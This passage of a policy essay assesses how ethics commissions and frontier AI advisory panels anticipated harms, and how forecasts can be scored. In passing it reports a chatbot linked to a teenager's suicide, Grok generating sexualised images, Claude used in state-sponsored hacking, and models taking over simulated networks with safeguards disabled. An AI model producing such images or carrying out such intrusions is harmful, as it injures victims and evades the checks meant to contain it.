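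The EU group did much better on chatbots as companions. It warned that constant contact with "social" AI could affect people's relationships and mental wellbeing. It asked developers whether their systems encouraged people to become attached to them, and whether the systems made clear that they had no feelings. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American charity, 72 per cent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once. A fourteen-year-old in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother sued, and the company settled in January 2026. The group had identified the harm and roughly how it would arise, but its questions were not binding, so this was an *unheeded warning*. The German commission deserves nearly as much credit, because it wanted action against addictive designs and the deliberate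 exploitation of people's weaknesses.

The size of the harm is uncertain. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But about one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in any year, so many of these people would have been in distress even without a chatbot, and it may have helped some of them.

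The commissions failed more clearly on fabricated images. The German commission warned that digital technology could foster political manipulation, but too vaguely to score. The EU group wanted people to know when they were talking to a machine, but it did not ask for labels on fake pictures of real people, although face-swapped pornography had been spreading online since late 2017. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The EU has since banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

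Both European bodies also treated AI mainly as something that hackers might attack. The EU group asked developers to consider whether a system could be used for harm and, if so, whether to hold it back, but it did not mention hacking among the harmful uses. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state using its Claude model against about thirty organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. The failure to foresee hacking by AI was a *miss* with little excuse, because in February 2018, before any of the three bodies existed, 26 researchers had published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which warned of automated hacking and convincing fake videos.

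### Guidelines and incident records

Many other organisations wrote principles for AI in those years. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 of these documents in 2019 and recorded which principles each contained. Transparency appeared in 73 and fairness in 68, but privacy appeared in only 47 and sustainability in 14.

To see what went wrong in practice, Mengyi Wei and Zhixuan Zhou sorted 150 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures, by application and type of harm. Service robots, language and vision models, and self-driving cars were the most common applications. Racial discrimination was common, as one would expect from the guidelines, but so was physical danger. Wei and Zhou thought the guidelines had had little effect, probably because they were too vague.

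The larger mismatch came later, because most of the guidelines were addressed to developers who meant well, whereas many of the new cases involve people who use AI to cheat or humiliate someone else. TIME magazine's analysis of the same database found that since 2023 incidents with deepfake videos had outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, face recognition and content moderation combined. Experts were slow to catch up on other subjects too. In 2024 Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT examined 43 published lists of AI risks and found that 71 per cent covered discrimination or toxic content, 44 per cent covered misinformation, and 41 per cent covered problems such as overreliance on a system.

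The database probably exaggerates the gap, however, because it depends on what journalists notice. A fake video of a politician makes the news within hours, while a woman whose application is rejected by software usually never learns that there was anything to report.

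## Why commissions missed what they missed

The AI guidelines of 2019 mostly overlooked deliberate misuse, and earlier commissions also missed problems, too many for bad luck to explain. Part of the cause is how governments set commissions up, and part is how hard it is to predict what people will do with a new technology. When a commission's warning goes unheeded, it is usually just because nobody has to follow its advice.

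### Remits built around one user

Officials usually ask for advice on something their own department regulates, so they describe the users it already knows. The 1997 task force on genetic testing considered patients and excluded the police, and New York's law covered city agencies and excluded companies. The German commissioners narrowed their own task by concentrating on Levels 4 and 5 of driving automation, although the cars on sale were Level 2.

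A commission's remit can also go out of date while it is still working. In 1974 Congress told the National Commission to study research on people in institutions for the mentally infirm, while American hospitals were discharging many such patients. Some of the former members and staff whom Gray surveyed thought the wording had given their report a peculiar emphasis.

Adding subjects to a commission's mandate does not solve the problem. Gray's respondents called three of the National Commission's ten reports failures, and all three covered subjects far from its main work on human experiments. Gray compares a commission's mandate to a Christmas tree on which legislators hang their pet projects. The commissioners had not been chosen for their interest in these extra subjects, and none of them took the subjects up.

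The President's Commission of the early 1980s could choose some of its own subjects. While working on the definition of death, its members decided to write about when doctors may stop life-sustaining treatment. Gray found 36 court cases that cited the resulting report, far more than cited any other report by either commission. This is only one example, but it suggests that commissioners should be free to pursue problems they come across.

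### Who sits on a commission

Pykett, Antanavičiūtė and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics-policy advisory ecosystems*, interviewed 60 ethics advisers and civil servants in Britain, Germany and Australia. One British adviser said that appointments were "mostly about accidental networking". People who already know one another probably share some blind spots. Germany's standing Ethics Council is more formal. The government and parliament each nominate half of its 26 members, and the council publishes minority opinions. But its members also come largely from existing networks.

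Industry members seem to have weakened commissions' safeguards more than their foresight. In the EU's expert group they helped turn "red lines" into concerns, but the dangers stayed in the text. The 1997 task force, which also had industry members, clearly described the risk of unproven tests and was vague only about who should stop them. The Warnock committee had no company representatives, yet it missed multiple births and the sale of useless add-ons.

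The people missing from a commission may matter more. The German commission on driving had no member who spoke for pedestrians or cyclists, and its report does not mention emergency vehicles. A fire chief would probably have asked what a driverless car does when a fire engine needs to get past.

Politics can also change a commission before it finishes its work. Eight of the eleven members of the President's Commission were replaced in its last year, after Ronald Reagan's election. Gray's respondents complained that the new members had watered down a report on access to health care. Gray recommends appointing all members for a commission's full term, then starting a new commission.

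### The genome project's alternative

The Human Genome Project tried funding research instead of appointing a commission. James Watson, its first director at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced the idea at a press conference in October 1988. The project set aside 3 per cent of its budget to study its own ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), and the NIH soon raised its portion to 5 per cent.

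Michael Yesley worked on both models, as staff director of the National Commission in the 1970s and later as coordinator of the smaller ELSI programme at the US Department of Energy. In 2008 he published a comparison that strongly favoured the commission. The commission's five scientists and six non-scientists met every month for four years, in public and without supervision by the agency that funded them. The health secretary had to carry out their recommendations or explain why not, and most became regulations.

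Yesley found that the ELSI programme had little effect on policy, although it had by then given out more than US$200 million. The scientists who ran the genome project also chose the subjects for the grants, and no independent body decided which questions policymakers needed to answer or turned the results into recommendations. Yesley found no grants on embryonic stem cells among the roughly 800 awarded, even though the cells were then the subject of a worldwide dispute. Nearly every state had passed laws on genetic privacy or discrimination with little or no help from the programme.

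*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes events that support his point about control. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a book on behavioural genetics that the programme's working group had planned, and the group's chair, Lori Andrews, resigned in protest. She later reported Watson saying he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". By 1997 the working group had ceased to function, so the task force on genetic testing, which it had set up, lost its sponsor in the year it reported.

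The programme's defenders point to practical results. Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, describe seven studies of cystic fibrosis carrier screening that led to a national conference in 1997 and then to guidelines for doctors. They also think early ELSI work on discrimination laid a foundation for the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. Dolan and colleagues add that ELSI research informed a report that became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case on Myriad's gene patents.

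Yesley wrote before the Act passed and before the court's 2013 ruling, so he could not have counted either. But he had observed that the Act's supporters could cite almost no ELSI research, which makes the claim about the Act doubtful. The claim about gene patents is stronger because the research can be traced through a particular report. All these authors have a stake in the answer. Yesley was defending his old commission, Boyer and McEwen helped run the ELSI programme, and Dolan and colleagues work with a centre it funds. Even so, Dolan and colleagues agree with Yesley that bodies outside the NIH should make national science policy.

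This comparison is about influence. The commission's record on foresight is weaker, since its special study of future problems was one of its failures. Boyer and McEwen argue that the ELSI research critics dismissed as too speculative often became the most influential. For example, work from the 1990s on altering inherited genes now informs the debate about CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. They also concede that people in the 1990s had "scarcely envisioned" the ancestry-testing industry.

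The ELSI programme still exists. Its share of the budget was US$23.53 million in 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). NHGRI's *GSWG Council Update* (2026) records that in May 2026 the institute's outside advisers asked it to make clear that it still values and funds such research.

### Far-off dangers and present ones

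Some critics think ethicists overlook ordinary harms because they are busy with spectacular ones. Nordmann made this case against the ethics of nanotechnology in *If and Then* (2007). He objected to arguments that start with "if" and end with a demand for action now. For instance, a writer supposes that scientists might one day be able to extend life indefinitely, and a few sentences later treats anyone who doubts the research as failing to save lives. The writer has stopped asking whether the technology is likely to work, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

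Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is scarce, and that time spent on implausible futures leaves less for technologies already changing people's lives. The German commission on driving fits this criticism well, because it wrote far more about choosing between victims than about drivers who stop paying attention.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache disagreed with Nordmann in 2008, arguing that ethicists should concentrate on what matters most, whether or not it is speculative. She argued that an unlikely event can deserve attention if it would be terrible enough, and that a likely one can be too trivial to discuss. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

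There is some evidence that attention to distant dangers does not crowd out concern about present ones. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, and others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation.

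That is good news about public opinion, but it does not settle the question for commissions, because a committee must divide a few meetings between concerns that a person can hold at the same time.

Speculative fears are also hard to dismiss. Schick (2014), in *Lessons for the Future*, observed that after more than a decade of debate about human enhancement, few of the technologies had advanced far enough to raise the questions ethicists were discussing. Companies have since begun ranking embryos by predicted intelligence, much as some of Warnock's witnesses had feared. Nordmann's test of credibility would probably have excluded that fear in 1984. His argument works better as advice about how much attention to give speculative subjects than as a rule about which ones to leave out.

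### When the values change too

Even a commission that forecast a technology perfectly could misjudge how people would come to see it. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and several colleagues have argued that technologies change the moral standards people use to judge them, which they call *technomoral change*. When a new technology makes something possible, people start to feel responsible for doing it or not doing it. Before prenatal tests, for example, parents regarded having a child with Down's syndrome as a matter of fate. Once a test exists, other people may treat having the child as the parents' choice and ask them to justify it.

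Donor anonymity is the clearest case among the commissions of a standard that later changed. The Warnock committee judged it by the standards of 1984, and twenty years later Warnock had changed her mind. The standard for stored tissue also changed. In the early 1990s scientists could reuse blood and tissue samples without asking the donors if they removed the names. In 1995 a group of ELSI researchers, genetic scientists and pathologists recommended asking for consent. Boyer and McEwen recall that many scientists complained about the cost and delay, but that most came to accept the practice over the next quarter of a century. A later ELSI study found that most donors were willing to have their samples reused but wanted researchers to ask them. In this case ethicists helped to change the standard, rather than merely failing to predict the change.

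Marianne Boenink, Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding suggested in 2010 that ethicists write scenarios in which morals change along with technology. The writer describes current practices and beliefs, introduces a new technology, works out the arguments it would provoke, and imagines how people might settle them. Writers can draw on arguments that recur with almost every technology, such as the claim that people always get used to new things.

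Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek took a more empirical approach, studying online comments about Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small screen, to see how people were rethinking privacy before many of them had met anyone wearing it. A commission could do this cheaply. But neither method shows whether a change in values is an improvement, and a forecast that people will accept something can easily become an argument for allowing it.

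### How good are technology forecasts?

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In 2002 a panel convened by Richard Albright judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, but in every other field fewer than half were.

The time horizon makes a large difference. In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy working for the US Defense Department, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the predicted interval, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and still count.

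| Time horizon | Successful forecasts |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 years | 38% |
| 6 to 10 years | 39% |
| More than 10 years | 14% |

In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues examined nine features of technology forecasts and found that only how far ahead they looked and the method used significantly affected their accuracy. Forecasters who extrapolated from numerical data were the most accurate about dates. Expert panels were better at predicting whether something would happen.

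Ethics commissions mostly look more than ten years ahead without numerical trends to go on, so they should expect to get the timing wrong. Their warnings can still be useful even if the harm arrives ten years later than predicted. The HEW committee of 1973 has less excuse, because it expected no dramatic breakthroughs in computing, the field that forecasters have predicted best.

A commission also has a harder task than Kahn and Wiener had, because it must predict what people will do with an invention. Suppose a harm depends on three things: the technology works, it becomes cheap, and criminals find a use for it. If a commission has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each, and the three are independent, its chance of being right about all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent.

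Researchers know their own inventions best. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to describe the possible effects of their work on society. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed a sample of these statements and found that they covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how specific they were. No published study appears to have checked how well the statements predicted later events. In 2023 Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, most of whom thought it important to anticipate unintended consequences but seldom did so.

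### Getting advice adopted

Gray's survey gives a rough idea of how often good advice has an effect. The two American commissions issued twenty reports between them. Their former members and staff, who might have been more lenient than outsiders, judged five to be clear successes, eight to be partly successful and seven to have failed or gone unused.

Advice was more likely to be adopted when a particular agency could act on it and someone outside the commission wanted it to. The President's Commission recommended that all federal agencies use the same rules to protect human subjects, and over the next decade they did. Its report on compensating people injured in research needed action by the health department, but hardly anyone outside the commission was asking for that, and officials didn't pursue it. In its report on informed consent, the commission asked doctors in general to share decisions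 with patients, so nobody in particular was responsible for making the change. Advice published early in a commission's life was also more likely to be adopted, because the members were still there to argue for it.

The duty to respond helped the National Commission, but it was not enough. The health department proposed regulations in response to the report on people in mental institutions but never adopted them. Britain has even weaker arrangements for following up advice. Emma Norris and Marcus Shepheard of the Institute for Government, a think tank, found in 2017 that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 public inquiries held since 1990.

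Pykett and colleagues think advisers often have to trade independence for influence. An independent body can choose its questions, but ministers can ignore its answers. Advisers inside government are closer to decisions, but officials may want them only for show. One Australian adviser described public bodies that appoint ethicists "to rubber-stamp", and a British one warned that some officials go to whichever committee they already know. Being close to the work does not guarantee influence. Britain's health service appointed an ethics board when it developed a contact-tracing app during the Covid-19 pandemic, but researchers found that ethics played little part in the developers' daily decisions.

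Jordan Tama, a political scientist, found that American national security commissions were more likely to change policy if the government created them in response to a crisis and gave them a narrow task. A German adviser similarly told Pykett and colleagues that ethics, in the adviser's experience, gets attention only after "a bit of a shock moment". This is a serious handicap for commissions meant to look ahead, because before a harm occurs there are no victims to demand safeguards. Even after the HEW committee described wrong matches in 1973, Congress took fifteen years to make federal agencies check matches.

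## 2019–2026: Advisory panels for frontier AI

The panels that advise on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are late to address the models already in wide use. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). But the models that worry the advisers most are usually unreleased, so each new version gives them another chance to advise before deployment.

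### Scientific assessments

In November 2023 the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries attending agreed to support a shared review of the evidence on AI risks. Britain paid for the review and supplied staff from its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests new models. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the review. Its *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists 96 contributors, including a panel nominated by 30 governments, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD.

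The experts had full control over the text. They covered only general-purpose AI, set its benefits aside and recommended no specific policies. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), also recommended none. Governments therefore have no recommendations to reject, and they are not required to reply. So far, the clearest use of the report is by other advisers, such as California's working group, which adopted the report's definition of artificial general intelligence.

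The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025, and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms the following February. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reports that 117 countries, including China and Russia, voted for the panel and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel may examine the opportunities, risks and effects of civilian AI. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political".

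The UN panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. Its members warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do (United Nations, 2026). Governments do not have to respond to the warning. More importantly, the United States, home to the leading AI companies, had already voted against appointing the panel.

Avoiding recommendations probably helps keep rival governments involved, but it leaves out half of what earlier commissions did. The Warnock committee's lasting success was a regulator it proposed, and it would have had far less influence if it had only summarised the embryology.

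### Company bodies

Google announced a council of eight outsiders on 26 March 2019 to advise it on difficult uses of AI, such as face recognition. The council was to meet four times that year. One member was Luciano Floridi, who was also in the EU's expert group. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition objecting to another member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

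OpenAI's council has lasted longer. The company chose the members, who study how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health, and introduced them in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). They may advise on products, research and policy, but OpenAI "remains accountable" for its choices, so it may ignore their advice without explaining why.

OpenAI has taken some of the council's advice. In February 2026 it announced that it would let adults name a trusted contact, a feature it had developed with experts from the council. But the council unanimously opposed a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced within hours of the council's launch, surprising his own staff. The Decoder reports that advisers warned of a "sexy suicide coach". In early March OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely but said the feature was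 still coming. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the council's opinion influenced the decision, and they know what that opinion was only because journalists reported it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, according to Anthropic. The number of directors they could elect grew over time, and in 2026 directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board. The trustees also advise the company's leaders. They have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors in consultation with the company.

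The trustees can replace most of Anthropic's directors but cannot order the company to follow their advice, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic does not appear to have published any case in which it took or refused the trustees' advice. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026 and later stepped down to work for Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he was partial as a trustee, but the ban on holding a financial stake in the company applies to trustees only while they serve, and a trustee who might want a job there is less independent than the rule implies.

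### Government groups

Before joining the Trust, Cuéllar was one of three academics who led a working group for California. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill to regulate the largest models in September 2024 and asked the three for advice instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, drafted by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), came out in June 2025 after a round of public comments. It favoured more disclosure by companies, legal protection for whistleblowers, assessments by outsiders, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release, but did not argue for any particular bill.

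No one was required to respond to the group's recommendations, but the legislature did. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a new bill sought to implement them and was "much narrower" than the one Newsom had vetoed. Newsom signed the new bill that September. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though it does not require them to use any. It also protects whistleblowers.

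This is the best example of a frontier AI panel's advice being followed, and it fits what Bradford Gray found about the American commissions. Someone outside the panel wanted the advice, since the senator whose bill Newsom had vetoed was ready to try again. Newsom had also commissioned the report himself, and he had to sign the law.

The "Super Intelligence Force", a federal task force that Donald Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is less like an ethics commission. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Clayton as its leader and names as other members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The members are to coordinate federal policy so that the United States keeps its lead in AI, and to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among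 others. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

All four are officials who serve the president they advise. The announcement did not require the task force to publish anything, and it does not appear to have released any advice by early December. A week earlier, AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement that largely leaves them to police themselves, so the task force's first important decision may be whether to accept that arrangement.

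### What the experts expected of AI hackers

The International AI Safety Report has made claims about AI hacking often enough that readers can check them. In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found no substantial evidence yet that AI was automating sophisticated attacks. The January 2025 report described "growing but currently limited risks". Models could do hacking tasks of low and medium difficulty, but without hints they could not solve any puzzle that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. No published system had broken into a real network on its own.

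Eight months later Anthropic caught the hackers who had used Claude against about thirty organisations. In April 2026 a model became the first to complete "The Last Ones", the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version. The later version also broke into a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

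In December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the institute's hardest network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. OpenAI had already decided it could not rule out its own "Critical" rating for Astra. A model can reach that rating by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

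The 2025 account was accurate when the experts wrote it but out of date within months. They foresaw the direction and named likely victims, such as hospitals with small security budgets and old equipment, explaining that attackers could adopt AI faster than such hospitals could. By the standard used for earlier commissions, their warning about AI-assisted attacks is a *hit*. On timing, however, they said only that rapid progress made large-scale risks "difficult to rule out" in the near term, which would have been a fair description whether models took one year or ten to master hacking.

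The experts stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note at the front asking people to read all the risk assessments with that in mind. The first interim update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed in October. It contained evidence that success in hacking tests was carrying over into real attacks and defences. Another update came out in November, and the second full report, in February 2026, was the fifth publication in 21 months.

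### What earlier commissions suggest

Some mistakes of earlier commissions would be easy for the new panels to avoid, such as leaving out a subject without anyone noticing. The 1997 task force on genetic testing defined its subject in a way that excluded police and ancestry databases, and no other body took them up before millions of people had joined. California's group did better by listing subjects it left out, including jobs, the environmental effects of data centres and many kinds of misuse. But a list helps only if whoever appointed the panel then assigns each item to someone else. Military AI risks being overlooked because Bengio's team left out military drones and robots, the UN panel covers only civilian uses, and the EU's AI Act exempts military systems.

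Panels should also study how companies and users behave. Officials kept Robodebt running after lawyers had objected, Cruise's staff did not tell regulators that a car had dragged a woman, and Tesla's drivers stopped watching the road. No test of the software would have revealed any of this in advance. The Security Institute's tests likewise cannot show whether a company will launch a model against advice, because they measure what the model can do. The dispute over erotica is more informative. The Decoder reports that Altman had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue, and advisers who want to know which warnings a company will resist should start with what it expects to earn.

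Advice needs a review date because both facts and values change. Britain still let new sperm and egg donors stay anonymous in 2004, twenty years after the Warnock committee recommended anonymity and well after many people had come to think it wrong. California has adopted a form of regular review for its frontier AI law. From 2027, a state department must advise every year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. Warnings need review too, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report partly does this by describing how the evidence on hacking had changed since the previous edition.

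In 1974 Congress gave the National Commission the right to a published reply within 180 days. None of the frontier AI panels has that right. OpenAI could grant it now by publishing the council's formal recommendations along with OpenAI's reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. The discussions could stay private, since companies may object that advisers would be less frank in public, and a council that unanimously opposes a product is presumably willing to be quoted. A duty to reply would show which warnings went unheeded, but it would not force anyone to act, as the unfinished rules on people in mental institutions showed.

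Finally, someone should tell the advisers what goes wrong after they give their advice, which nobody did systematically for genetic tests. Bommasani and colleagues recommended reporting of harmful events, and California now requires developers to report the most serious incidents to its emergency services office. The office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. But the working group finished its job in 2025, so the people who recommended the reports have no role in interpreting them. The UN panel, which will sit until 2029, could use them. The Cruise case shows that it should not rely on companies alone to supply them.

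### How to write a warning that can be scored

The warning "AI companions may isolate the young" is too vague to score, because it gives no age, date or measure of isolation.

A panel could tie the warning to a survey that another organisation will repeat. In November 2026 Gallup reported that 33 per cent of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries had used AI as a companion. A scorable version of the warning might read: "There is a 60 per cent chance that a Gallup survey published by the end of 2028, asking the same question of the same age group in the same countries, will find that at least 40 per cent have used AI as a companion."

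The usual way to mark such a forecast is the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the square of the difference between that number and the stated probability. Lower scores are better. If Gallup's figure reaches 40 per cent, the panel scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it doesn't, the panel scores (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36.

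| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the average score over many such forecasts is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster cannot control the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A panel that believes the chance is 60 per cent can therefore expect a score of 0.24 if it says so. If it exaggerates to 90 per cent to get attention, it can expect 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it could expect from always answering 50 per cent.

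This forecast is about how many young people use companions, not whether companions isolate them. Gallup also found that about 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, and a panel could add the chance that this share will fall below 90 per cent. Even a fall would not show whether companions caused it. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to look for such a friend. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a companion or not, and the panel could forecast the result of that experiment.

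A forecast with a date and a probability also needs a clearly defined event. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly", meaning at least 95 per cent probability, make cyberattacks more effective and efficient. Nobody has defined how to measure effectiveness, so the forecast is nearly as hard to prove wrong as the warning about companions. The centre could have made a bolder forecast by predicting how many times in ten attempts the best model would complete a named simulated attack.

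Probabilities could also help with the hardest problem in judging commissions, which is that a successful warning prevents the harm that would have shown it was right. A panel can publish the probability of the harm with its safeguard and the probability without it. If the safeguard is adopted and the harm does not occur, the two numbers are not proof that the safeguard worked, but they do record how much difference the panel predicted it would make.

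### How forecasters of AI have done

Several groups have asked experts for numerical forecasts of AI progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how well the best models would do on standard tests by June 2022. They expected a score of 12.7 per cent on a set of difficult mathematics problems, and the best model got 50.3 per cent. On a broad knowledge exam they expected 57.1 per cent, and the best model got 67.5 per cent. They overestimated progress on safety, predicting that image software would score 70.4 per cent on a test of how well it withstood deliberately altered pictures, when it reached 66.6 per cent.

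The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, ran a larger test in 2022, a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025, which gives the groups Brier scores of about 0.84 and 0.95, where 0 is a perfect forecast and 1 is the worst possible. Across four questions on AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

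In a later study by the same institute, biologists and biosecurity experts gave a median estimate of 0.3 per cent for the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if governments and companies then adopted certain safeguards. Earlier commissions never published estimates of a risk with and without safeguards. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do so well on the test before 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025.

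These panels have been fairly useful for measuring how wrong informed people can be, and about what. They have mostly underestimated how fast capabilities would advance, and a new panel should probably assume that its own members will too. There is much less evidence about how well they forecast harm. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, against 0.38 per cent for the superforecasters, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. No one will be able to check either estimate for a long time.

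Expert opinion also changes suddenly. In 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, and the combined answer was 2060. A year later, 2,778 researchers gave a combined answer of 2047. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of more than 300 experts every month, which should at least show such shifts as they happen.

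### Objections

AI changes faster than panels can report on it. Developments overtook the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report before it was published. This is a good reason to leave the assessment of capabilities to bodies like the AI Security Institute, which can test a model in days, but a weaker reason to give up on panels. Many of the worst problems that earlier commissions missed had little to do with what the machines could do, and involved savings targets, concealment and inattention, which were familiar long before computers.

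Others object that a figure such as 60 per cent makes a guess look precise. They are right about single events, as Fischhoff's example of nuclear war showed, and the extinction estimates are not measurements. But if a panel makes thirty forecasts a year, readers can check whether about six in ten of its 60 per cent forecasts come true. The panel could also publish the range of its members' answers. However, forecasting may lead members to prefer questions that surveys can settle and to neglect harms that nobody counts.

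A more basic objection is that ethical advice is not forecasting. The Warnock committee could not have used a survey to decide whether an embryo deserves protection, and OpenAI's advisers may have opposed erotica partly because they thought it wrong. Such judgements need reasons, and Brier scores do not apply to them. But most ethical advice rests partly on predictions, which advisers can state separately. For example, an adviser who calls a product dangerous for lonely teenagers is making a prediction about harm.

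The last objection, and the one the new panels can do least about, is that they have too little time. The Warnock committee proposed its 14-day limit 32 years before any laboratory came close to it, and Parliament took six of those years to write it into law. Frontier panels get a few months between one model and the next, and some harms may arrive before any law can. But short intervals also let panels check their predictions sooner. Bengio's team could compare its account of AI hacking with test results after fifteen months, while the Warnock committee's members learned whether they had been right about donors only in old age, if at all. If the UN panel puts dated forecasts in its first full report in 2027, many of them will come due before its members' term ends in February 2029.
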